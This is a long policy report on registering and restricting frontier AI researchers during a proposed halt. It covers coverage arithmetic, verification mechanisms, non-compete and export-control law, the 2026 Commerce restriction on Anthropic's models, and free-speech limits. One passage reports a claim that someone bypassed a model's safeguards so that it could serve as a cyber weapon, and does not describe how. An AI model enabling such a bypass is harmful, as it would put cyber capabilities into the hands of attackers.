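A compute test might catch more inventors in future. Barnett found that the speed of the hardware behind new methods was roughly doubling each year, which would take the median to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But he could count only the experiments that researchers reported. He also expects researchers to use less compute if chips become scarce, and a halt would make them scarce for this kind of work, so the trend could easily reverse.

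An exam could find people whom written records miss. Tristan Hume designed a take-home test for engineers who make Anthropic's code run faster on its chips, and about 1,000 candidates completed it over a year and a half. Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, so an official checking employers and author lists would have had no reason to notice them.

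However, Hume had to keep rewriting the test because Anthropic's own models kept beating it. Claude Opus 4 outscored almost all the human candidates, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on a new version within its two-hour limit. Hume eventually turned to odd puzzles with a tiny set of instructions. Opus 4.5 struggled with these, but they are not much like the job. A government could test candidates in a room without AI tools, but the test would then exclude tools they use at work.

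Self-declaration is the only test likely to find a lone researcher who has made a discovery at home and told nobody, though most people with something to hide would stay silent. A legal duty to declare could still be useful, because prosecutors could charge an engineer who had concealed five years of pre-training work without having to prove what she was researching now. The duty would have to be narrow, because if the wording were vague and the penalty were prison, tens of thousands of software developers might register out of fear.

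Each test misclassifies different people, so officials should combine them. Employers' returns could form the core of the list, and officials could check them against author lists and code records. People whom no employer would report, such as founders and independent researchers, could be required to declare themselves. Owning a large cluster seems a better reason for officials to ask questions than to register someone automatically. Exams suit licences better than registers, since people could fail on purpose to stay off a register.

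### Who reports changes, and who can read the list

The draft treaty's research articles set no rules for renewing or deleting an entry and give individuals no way to appeal. Most of the register's administration would have to be designed from scratch.

Ideally, when an engineer changed jobs, both the old employer and the new one would report the move, since either could forget or lie. If a laboratory reported a departure and nobody reported a hire within, say, thirty days, an official would contact the engineer. Most of these gaps would have ordinary explanations, such as a long holiday or a new baby. Universities and contractors would need to report moves too. Tax records could reveal an undeclared job in the same country, but not one abroad.

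The three-year renewal used for people who handle dangerous pathogens would be too slow. If the number of capable people grew by 25% a year, almost half of them would be newcomers after three years. Employers and researchers could instead confirm their details once a year, which would take a few minutes if nothing had changed.

Deciding when someone should come off the list is harder. In ordinary times, an engineer who left pre-training five years ago has probably fallen well behind, and her entry could lapse. A halt would stop the field from advancing, so her knowledge would stay current for much longer. That is a reason to keep people on the list through a halt, but it could mean decades of supervision for someone who now teaches school mathematics. A fixed term of perhaps five years from a person's last relevant work seems a fairer compromise, though any number here is somewhat arbitrary.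 Officials could extend the term only by giving reasons that the person could contest.

A person appealing her inclusion on the register can hardly prove that she does not know something, so the criteria should depend on facts that can be documented, such as dates, tasks and access to code. The appeals body would have to be independent of the agency that keeps the register. Some of its members would need to understand how frontier models are trained, but many of the people qualified to serve would be on the register themselves.

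The draft treaty would share the names with both Washington and Beijing. A more cautious design would have each government keep its own list and give foreign inspectors only the totals and a locked copy that the government could not alter later. If inspectors became suspicious of someone, they could ask the government to unlock that person's entry and prove it had been there all along. Scher suggests a related technique, a cryptographically signed ledger, for companies' code.

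Inspectors could test such a list for missing people even though they could not search it. For example, they could pick 100 names from old technical reports and ask for proof that each person had an entry. This would work well for researchers who had published but poorly for those at secretive companies.

### How quickly coverage could slip

A complete register could become incomplete as more people gain the relevant capabilities. For example, if a register starts with all 5,000 capable people, their number grows by 25% a year, and officials register 60% of the newcomers, there would be about 9,770 capable people after three years (5,000 × 1.25³). Of the 4,770 newcomers, about 2,860 would be on the register and 1,910 would not, so it would cover about 80% of the total.

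More generally, if the register initially lists a share c of capable people, officials add a share q of newcomers, and the number of capable people grows at a rate g each year, coverage after t years is q + (c − q)/(1 + g)ᵗ. The second term shrinks as newcomers outnumber the original group, so coverage approaches q. In this example, it falls to about 64% after ten years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and rounds the numbers of people to the nearest ten.

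| Change to the example | Capable people after three years | Missing from the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9,770 | 1,910 | 80% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 6,660 | 660 | 90% |
| Growth of 50% a year | 16,880 | 4,750 | 72% |
| 30% of newcomers caught | 9,770 | 3,340 | 66% |
| 90% of newcomers caught | 9,770 | 480 | 95% |
| Only 80% listed at the start | 9,770 | 2,910 | 70% |
| A yearly search finds a quarter of those missing | 9,770 | 1,150 | 88% |

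Over these ranges, the share of newcomers identified matters most, so an agency with a limited budget would do better to track new recruits, doctoral students and start-ups than to perfect its records on famous researchers.

The example also assumes that nobody loses the relevant skills. If a tenth of capable people retired or fell behind each year while the total still grew by 25%, more of the total would be newcomers, and coverage would drop to 75%. If officials also never deleted old names, they would have about 9,000 entries for 9,770 capable people, so the list would look 92% complete.

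A halt would probably slow the growth, since it would eliminate most of the jobs where people learn these skills. With 5% growth and the same 60% catch rate, coverage after three years would be 95%. But officials would lose the employers and author lists that help them find newcomers. If they registered only 20% of newcomers, coverage would be 89%, still higher than in the original example.

Officials would not know what share of capable people the register included, but they could estimate it by comparing two lists, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose employers name 4,000 people, technical reports name 3,000, and 2,400 appear on both lists. Employers have then named 80% of the people in the reports. If they have also named 80% of all capable people, there are 5,000 such people, and 400 of them appear on neither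 list. The true number missing would probably be higher, because a company that hides an engineer from the government is likely to leave her out of its technical reports too.

### Which secrets the list would protect

Even a register that covered all 5,000 insiders would protect only what outsiders do not already know. In another illustrative example, laboratories discover 24 useful methods a year, and each becomes public after four months, taking the recent lag between closed and open models as a rough guide. After three years they have found 72 methods, of which eight are still secret. The insiders know all 72, but anyone can study the 64 that are public, including the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, of whom insiders could make up at most about 7%.

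The eight secret methods also keep changing. Within four months, all of them are public and eight newer ones have replaced them. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a four-month lead makes it 3^(4/12), or 1.44, times as efficient, so an outsider could make up for it with 44% more compute. This estimate leaves out tacit knowledge, which may be the better reason for tracking insiders.

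A halt that also stopped publication would make the register more valuable. If the draft treaty's ban on publishing and teaching covered the eight methods still secret on the first day, those methods would stay secret for as long as the insiders kept quiet. Outsiders could no longer learn them by waiting four months. They would need a leak, a defector or a discovery of their own, and they would have to work without reading one another's results.

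The 64 older methods would remain public, and some of the 70,000 people would have the ability and the few chips needed to rediscover part of the rest. Governments would probably negotiate for months before a halt, and a researcher who opposed it could post everything she knew the night before it began. A ban on publication would also leave officials without new author lists just when the secrets known to people on the register had become more valuable.

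### Scher's checks on people

With a register, officials would know whom to ask, but they would still need ways to find out what those people were doing. Scher lists 28 mechanisms: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitoring chips and three for stopping dangerous knowledge and systems from spreading. He informally ranks the mechanisms within each group, weighing their likely benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy.

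Whistleblower channels are the first measure against covert projects. Scher wants them to be secure and anonymous, with strong rewards, and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also meet regularly with employees in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence its staff. Employees could confidentially review their employer's declarations and report anything false.

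The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each participant had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year. With ten people, the chance would be under 10%. A government running a secret project would also choose the ten for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower.

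Interviews rank fourth in the same group, behind two kinds of intelligence gathering. Researchers could agree on a false story, but Baker and colleagues think they might struggle to tell it convincingly. They recommend limiting the questions to a narrow range agreed beforehand, so that interviews are not used to collect trade secrets.

For declared organisations, Scher ranks automated review of their code first and resident auditors second. The auditors would work there full time, like the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher ranks attestations sixth. Perhaps five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that no restricted research was active or planned. Scher considers this cheap but useless against a highly competent cheat. Attestations might work slightly better if officials picked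 the signatories from the register instead of letting the company choose.

Pre-registration of research plans ranks seventh. It would mainly prevent accidental violations, since researchers would learn that a project was forbidden before starting it. It would also leave them with fewer excuses, because anyone who skipped the process would already have broken a rule. Its weakness is that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead.

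A register would therefore help most with covert projects, where Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. For organisations already under inspection, he prefers automated tools, which could protect privacy by involving a person only when they flag a problem.

Scher informally guesses that prohibition would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. For 5,000 full-time researchers, that implies the equivalent of 50 to 500 would carry on. He reasons that most people obey the law, that the work would acquire a stigma, and that investors would withdraw, though the size of the drop would depend on credible enforcement. If he is roughly right, the ban itself would stop most of the research, and officials would need the register mainly to find the few hundred people who ignored it. Those people would have the strongest reasons to stay off the list, so a register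 that covered 80% of all capable people might include far fewer than 80% of those who ignored the ban.

### Spies, police and automated researchers

A list of everyone able to train a frontier model would be valuable to recruiters and foreign spies. Much of this information is already public, as the study of DeepSeek's authors shows, but less is public about secretive companies such as Anthropic and xAI. A register would add their engineers' names and show where everyone currently worked. Officials could limit the damage from a theft by recording little more than an identity number, an employer and some dates, and by storing interview notes elsewhere. Even so, the effects would last for years, because the engineers listed would still have the knowledge that made them targets.

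Governments could also use the register for repression. They might list a critic to restrict her, or use the entries to work out who had spoken to a journalist. The usual safeguards would be written criteria, a log of everyone who opened an entry, independent appeals and a date on which the register would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any compliance-checking tool that can also punish people. These rules could work reasonably well where courts can overrule the police. They would do little in a state that jails dissidents, and a halt would need some of those states to take part. An international agreement might even give such a government a respectable reason to keep the register. None of these safeguards solves the problem, so it counts as a drawback of the policy.

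The register will also become less useful as AI systems take over research. Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute today, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at the work. A secret project could then be run by a few people who had never trained a model and so would not meet any of the register's skill-based tests for entry. Baker and colleagues expect that humans might still lead organisations, build data centres and oversee AI systems in use, so officials could list the people who control large clusters and the AI systems running on them. Officials would first need to know how much of the research AI was already doing. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose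 how they use AI*). Governments could use those disclosures to decide when to shift funding from listing engineers to finding chips.

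## What the law allows employers and governments to restrict

Officials could learn from a register that an engineer was about to join a rival laboratory or move abroad, but stopping her would require a separate legal power. To prevent such moves, employers rely mostly on contracts and the US government mostly on export law. Both leave large gaps, and the largest for employers is in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

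### Non-compete clauses in California

A non-compete clause often lasts six months to two years after an employee leaves. If she joins a competitor in that time, her old employer can ask a court to order her to stop working there. Many disputes never reach court, because the new employer would rather hire somebody else than fight a lawsuit.

In California, an employer cannot enforce a non-compete clause against a former employee. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints when an accountant named Edwards sued his former firm. Legislators later wrote that ruling into the statute, so courts must now void an employee's non-compete clause "no matter how narrowly tailored", according to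 Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16600* (2026).

Two other additions took effect in January 2024. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful even to put a non-compete clause in an employment contract. Vaquill AI (2026) checked the official text on 6 October 2026 and found the section still in force. Section 16600.5 lets workers sue an employer who tries to enforce a void clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). It applies even if the worker signed the contract outside California.

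California's reasons are partly economic. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023), the state wants its employers to be free to hire people from anywhere and considers this freedom essential to competition. But it is unclear how far one state can cancel contracts made in another. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* describes several competing readings of section 16600.5, and by the time it was published, no California appeals court had chosen between them. A judge in another state might apply that state's own law instead.

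California allows a non-compete clause when an owner sells a business, so a founder who sells her start-up to a larger laboratory can promise not to compete with the buyer, but the engineers she employed cannot.

### The federal ban and Florida's opposite course

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-compete clauses nationwide. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, ruling that the commission had no power to make it. In September 2025, under a new chairman, the FTC announced a 3–1 vote to drop its appeals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had challenged the rule, reported on 8 September that the appeals court had dismissed the Texas case.

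The commission now pursues individual employers. Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025) describes an early case in which the commission ordered the country's largest pet cremation business to stop enforcing non-competes against nearly 1,800 employees. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter objected that cases like this do not help an engineer in Florida. Ferguson and Holyoak, who voted to drop the appeals, pointed out that the previous commission had brought only four non-compete cases in four years.

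Florida has made non-competes much stronger. Under its CHOICE Act, in force since 1 July 2025, courts must issue injunctions to enforce qualifying non-competes of up to four years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Florida's New CHOICE Act Authorizes Garden Leave* (2025). The act covers people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, which would include almost any frontier AI engineer. Usually the employer has to justify the restriction, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Florida Expands Noncompete Enforceability* explains that under the act, an employee who wants to escape the injunction must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the agreement is unenforceable or is not needed to prevent unfair competition.

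The act also allows up to four years of garden leave. Morrison Foerster's *Florida Doubles Down on Non-Competes as Florida CHOICE Act Becomes Law* notes that the employer must keep paying base salary during that time. For an engineer with a base salary of $350,000, four years would cost $1.4 million, which is little to a company that spends billions on chips. The engineer would lose more, because much of what she knew would be out of date after four years away.

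Florida also tries to apply its law to employees who live elsewhere. If a company has its main office in Florida and its contract chooses Florida law, the act overrides conflicting rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Florida CHOICE Act*. An engineer working from San Francisco for such a company would have a contract that is void under California law but that Florida courts must enforce. The result might depend on which side sued first. None of the leading laboratories is based in Florida, so the conflict is mostly hypothetical for now, but a company could move there partly to keep its staff.

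### Britain and China

Google DeepMind's main office is in London, where it can use non-compete agreements that California would void. Business Insider, citing former employees, reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff had six-month non-competes and that some senior researchers had to wait a year before joining a competitor. Some of them spent that time on full pay with no work to do. Google responded that it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape.

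British courts presume that a non-compete clause is an unlawful restraint of trade unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Garden leave is usually easier to defend because the employee is still paid. A court may shorten a non-compete, or refuse to enforce it, if the employee has already spent months on garden leave.

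In May 2023 the government promised to limit non-competes to three months, but it left office without passing a law. The next government published a working paper in November 2025, whose options included a limit on length, a ban for people below a pay threshold and a complete ban. It took comments until February 2026. A ban that applied only below a pay threshold would leave the rules unchanged for most AI researchers.

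China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. It limits them to two years and requires the employer to pay the former employee every month. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since September 2025, a non-compete does not bind someone who never had access to the company's secrets. Labour ministry guidance issued the same month recommends monthly payments of at least 30% of the employee's previous average pay, or 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year. At the recommended minimum, a Chinese developer could keep an engineer who earned $150,000 a year from joining a rival for two years by paying about $150,000 in total.

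These contracts would work poorly under a halt agreement, even in London or Miami. They exist to protect an employer, who can choose not to enforce them. A laboratory that had to close its frontier programme might have no money or reason to pay former staff to stay at home, and a British court might doubt that the laboratory still had a legitimate interest to protect. The clauses also restrict work for competitors, so they might not cover a military laboratory abroad that sells nothing. Even if they did, the old employer would have to find a foreign court willing to enforce them.

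### Secrets, silence and pay

An employer that cannot stop an engineer from changing jobs can still sue her if she takes trade secrets. Some American courts go further and accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets them block a move if the new job is so similar to the old one that she could not do it without using her old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, from 1995, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for its sports drinks took a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. A federal appeals court kept him out of the job for about five months, although nobody had shown that he took any documents.

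The doctrine would suit AI laboratories, because much of what they want to protect is in their engineers' memories. But a California appeals court rejected it in 2002, reasoning that it would give employers a non-compete clause the employee had never signed. The federal trade-secrets law of 2016 also limits it. A judge must base any conditions on a person's new job on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, and not "merely on the information the person knows". This is a difficulty for anyone planning a register of researchers, because the register would list people for what they know.

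xAI's lawsuits of 2025 show what a court in California asks for. Within days of the suit against Xuechen Li, the engineer accused of copying files, Judge Rita Lin ordered him to hand over his devices and accounts, and temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI made sure its files were gone. xAI could point to specific files, so it obtained in effect a short non-compete.

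In February 2026 the same judge dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI itself, though she allowed xAI to file a new version. xAI had described several employees who left for OpenAI, some of whom had allegedly taken files. But it had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts, or that the employees used the stolen material in their new jobs. Hiring a rival's engineers was not enough to support the claim. A laboratory can therefore recruit a whole team in California fairly safely if the new staff bring only what they remember.

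Confidentiality agreements, like trade-secret law, do not cover an engineer's general skill. Some companies have instead tried to make leaving expensive. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers included a term under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the term after a public outcry and released former staff from it.

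Employers more commonly try to keep people by paying them in shares that they receive gradually. An engineer who is granted $8 million in shares, spread evenly over four years, gives up $6 million if she resigns after one. A rival that wants her badly enough can replace the money, as Meta has shown. In January 2026 California also began to ban most contracts that make workers repay their employer when they leave. A company may still recover part of a signing bonus, but only within two years and under strict conditions. Retention pay would probably fail during a halt, when it would be most useful, because shares in a company that could no longer build frontier models might be worth very little.

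### Deemed exports

The US government can restrict some researchers more directly. Under the Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This applies even if no file or device crosses a border. Lawfare gives the example of an American talking to a Canadian in a Manhattan office.

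The rule applies to staff on H-1B and other temporary visas, as *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) warns technology companies, but not to American citizens or permanent residents. If such an employee needs controlled technology for her work, her employer must apply for a licence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) explains that each application covers one person and includes her résumé, which officials examine for signs that she might pass the technology on. While they decide, her employer must keep her away from the controlled work. Licence exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

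This is probably the closest thing in American law to an individual licence for AI researchers. Companies with controlled technology also keep something like a small register. Their technology control plans set out who may see which technology, and they screen staff on that basis. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories do the same in tiers, with a simple check for most foreign employees and a much deeper one for the few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards.

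However, the rule covers only technology that the government has chosen to control, and hardly any of what a pre-training engineer knows is on the list. Methods for training language models have no separate entry. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that contained it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) report that the Trump administration formally removed the entry in November 2026. The new rule tightened controls on chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so American policy was moving from know-how towards hardware.

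### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Officials can also control something that is not on the list. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5, then its two most capable models, to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The letter explicitly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, is based on a copy of the letter.

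Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists "foreign national Anthropic employees" among the people the order required the company to cut off. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it disabled both models for all its customers that evening. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, that many of the company's foreign employees would be unable to use the models. Just Security confirms that Anthropic also blocked these employees' access. The number of employees affected is unclear because Anthropic does not publish it.

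In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with selected outside organisations and their foreign staff, from the controls on Mythos 5 only (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The restriction on foreign staff therefore lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 for the other model. It limited which models they could use but not whom they could work for.

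The government and the company disagreed about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass let the model find only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

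Lawyers also disagreed about the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it had a legal framework that was plausible on its face. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without the usual public consultation, and it had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. The law firm Mayer Brown was more doubtful in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. For years the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Part of the letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, which is a weak basis for restricting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the department withdrew the controls so soon that a court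 may have had little left to decide.

The episode shows how quickly the government can separate foreign researchers from a model, including those who may know how to fix it. Rozenshtein warned that even a control limited to the weights could shut out researchers needed to repair the flaw that worried the government. Officials had considered a general ban on foreign nationals working on such models before the president's executive order of June 2026, so the idea could return. Gold's source said the ban never reached a draft.

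Immigration law gives the government another way to put pressure on foreign staff. An H-1B worker who loses her job has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period. Anthropic warned investors in a filing for its share listing that its political positions could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). The government approved H-1B visas for 219 Anthropic workers between the 2021 and 2026 financial years. But forcing a researcher to leave is a poor way to control what she knows, because she takes that knowledge with her.

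### The chip rule that reached Americans abroad

Deemed-export rules cannot stop an American citizen from taking her skills to another country. The nearest precedent for such a restriction is a rule the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022 to slow advanced chip-making in China. Most of the rule restricted machines and chips, but one part restricted "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies. From 12 October, they needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips at factories in China, even if everything they supplied or serviced came from outside the United States.

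The rule forbade particular kinds of help, such as delivering or servicing equipment for a factory that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below. It did not name individuals or forbid Americans to hold jobs at Chinese companies, but an engineer whose whole job was to provide that help had to stop doing that job.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China until it knew more. The Wall Street Journal reported that American equipment suppliers were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese chipmaker. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. Naura, a Chinese equipment company, told its American engineers to stop development work. Social media stories that every American in the industry had resigned overnight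 were exaggerated, and nobody has published a reliable count of departures.

The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many had been born in China or Taiwan and had built careers in the United States before returning. The rule forced them to choose between their American citizenship and their careers. At least one of them, Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, chose his career. By AMEC's 2024 annual report, he was a Chinese citizen and still running the company.

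A year later the department narrowed the rule by exempting Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, which solved ASML's problem. The rule now mainly restricts Americans who work for Chinese companies or for themselves.

The chip rule worked quickly because large companies did most of the enforcing, and because officials could define the forbidden work by a physical factory and the width of a circuit. A similar rule for AI would need a list of foreign laboratories or a definition of frontier training. It would also be harder to enforce against AI engineers who gave advice by video call, whereas chip engineers usually have to be next to the machine. The chip rule's effect on China's industry is hard to judge, because the United States cut off much of the equipment at the same time.

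The legal authority is also narrow. Congress has let the department control what Americans do to support nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence. The 2022 rule relied on the argument that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. Officials could probably make a similar argument about frontier models, but the link would be easier to challenge for a civilian company. The proposed ENFORCE Act would settle the matter by allowing controls on US persons who work on AI, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*.

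### Research as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and much of a researcher's work is writing papers, giving talks and sharing code. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get permission before they speak. A licence for individual researchers could be a prior restraint if it covered publishing or teaching.

The closest cases concern encryption, which the government once treated as a weapon. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code. Officials told him he needed an export licence, so he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him 2–1. The majority found that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline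 and no proper appeal to a court.

The ruling never became a lasting precedent. The full court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over programs he wanted to post online for his students. The government allowed him to export them as a printed chapter but required a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech. The judges also recognised that code does things as well as communicating ideas, so the government may regulate what code does if it has an important reason and burdens speech no more than necessary. The court sent the case back for a decision under the new export rules and did not strike any rules down.

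On this reasoning, a ban on training a large model would probably survive, because running thousands of chips is conduct. A ban on explaining how to train one would be much more likely to be struck down. Many research activities fall between these two cases, such as posting code for a new optimiser that anyone can run.

The best support for a ban on publication comes from the 1979 hydrogen-bomb case against the magazine The Progressive. A judge blocked the article for about six months, although the writer, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources and interviews. The judge thought that wrongly allowing publication could help lead to nuclear war, which he considered worse than delaying an article. The government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The judge was ruling on a specific article under an existing law on nuclear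 secrets, and Congress has passed no such law for AI. A court might also want much better evidence before accepting that a training method was equally dangerous.

The government has a stronger legal position when it restricts help to a particular foreign organisation. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a law against giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The majority stressed that people could still speak and write independently. A law against advising named foreign AI laboratories would resemble this one fairly closely, although the Court might treat a commercial laboratory differently from a terrorist group.

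### What would need a new law

A halt agreement would not change most of these limits, because under American law a treaty cannot override the Constitution. A treaty also cannot create a federal crime by itself, so Congress would have to pass a statute before prosecutors could enforce anything like Articles VIII and IX of the MIRI draft. The table lists the nearest existing power for each measure.

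| Measure | Closest power in current US law | What Congress would probably have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report who works on training | Screening and access records for controlled technology | A duty to report everyone, including citizens |
| Researchers declare themselves | None specific to AI | A duty limited to past, lawful work |
| Individual licence | Deemed-export licence for one foreign national | A licence for citizens, with clear criteria, deadlines and appeals |
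| Ban on helping foreign laboratories | Controls on US persons, tied to weapons and military intelligence | Explicit authority over AI work |
| Ban on publishing methods | Nuclear secrecy law | A secrecy law for AI, which courts might strike down |
| Exit approval | Power to refuse or revoke some passports | A general permission rule, which would face a serious constitutional challenge |

Officials could begin a partial register without Congress by studying author lists and asking companies to cooperate. But the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents use their First Amendment rights, unless a statute allows it or the records are part of authorised law enforcement. A list of who has published papers on training methods might well be such a record, so even a partial register would be legally safer if a statute authorised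 it.

If frontier research became a crime, the government could not require researchers to declare that they were still doing it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar requirement in 1965, when it ruled that the government could not make members of the Communist Party register, because registering would have meant confessing to something that could send them to prison. Congress could still require people to report work they had done while it was legal. That would produce a decent list of experienced engineers on the first day of a halt, but it could not force anyone to admit to continuing the work after that.

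Exit approval would be the hardest measure to introduce. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the State Department could not refuse passports to suspected Communists, because Congress had not given it that power. The Court also treated travel abroad as part of a citizen's liberty. In 1981 it let the department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents. But Agee had already done something the government considered dangerous, and most engineers on a register would not have.

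State law would be a smaller obstacle. California's section 16600 voids private noncompete contracts, so it would not block a federal licence. The state also gives job applicants rights over some background reports, including the right to ask for a copy, which is a problem if a report contains counterintelligence information. Just Security suggests that Congress override those rules for a few sensitive jobs, or that the government run the checks and tell the company only the result.

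Britain would face fewer legal barriers, because its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A judge could declare that a register or travel rule violated human rights, but the law would stay in force until Parliament changed it. The US Constitution might therefore protect researchers better than British law would.

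## What happened when employment restrictions changed

Someone whose employer can legally restrict where she works next may still leave by moving to a place where the restriction doesn't apply. Economists have measured how often this happens by studying US states that suddenly changed their rules on non-compete clauses. Other researchers have studied what scientists of Chinese origin did when the US government began investigating some of them. None of these studies covers AI researchers, but they record what skilled people did, not only what they said they would do.

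### Michigan's accidental experiment

From 1905 Michigan banned non-compete clauses about as strictly as California does. In March 1985 its legislature passed a new competition law that repealed several older statutes, one of which happened to contain the ban. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) found no mention of non-competes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. Two Michigan lawyers told them that the change had surprised the profession. Two years after the repeal, the legislature required the clauses to be reasonable but did not restore the ban.

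The accident is useful as evidence because legislators were not responding to anything inventors were doing. If they had changed the law because engineers kept leaving, it would be hard to separate the law's effect on departures from the departures that prompted it.

The study followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that did not enforce non-competes, such as California and Washington. A patent gives the inventor's home town and usually her employer, so consecutive patents with different employers suggest that she changed jobs. The study compared the change in Michigan after 1985 with the change in the other ten states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that all the states shared.

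Relative to the other states, Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed jobs within the state 19.8% less often once non-competes became enforceable. *Locked In* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites a smaller fall of 15.4% from the 2009 journal version. The number of job changes in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s but did not fall, while the other states' numbers kept rising, so the estimate depends on the assumption that Michigan's would otherwise have risen with them. Inventors at Michigan's car companies moved 26.4% more often, possibly because their industry was in turmoil.

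The effect was larger for specialists. Inventors whose range of technologies was one standard deviation narrower than average changed jobs a further 12.4% less often. Marx and colleagues explain this by comparing a C++ programmer, who can find work in almost any industry, with a speech recognition scientist, whose likely employers are nearly all competitors of her current employer. An engineer who specialises in pre-training is much more like the scientist than the programmer.

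Patents are an imperfect record of careers. Many inventors never patent, and a job that someone holds between two patents doesn't appear in the data. Deciding which patents belonged to the same person also involved guesswork, although stricter and looser ways of matching names gave similar results. Patents would be an even worse record of careers at AI laboratories, which keep many of their methods secret.

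### Did inventors leave the state?

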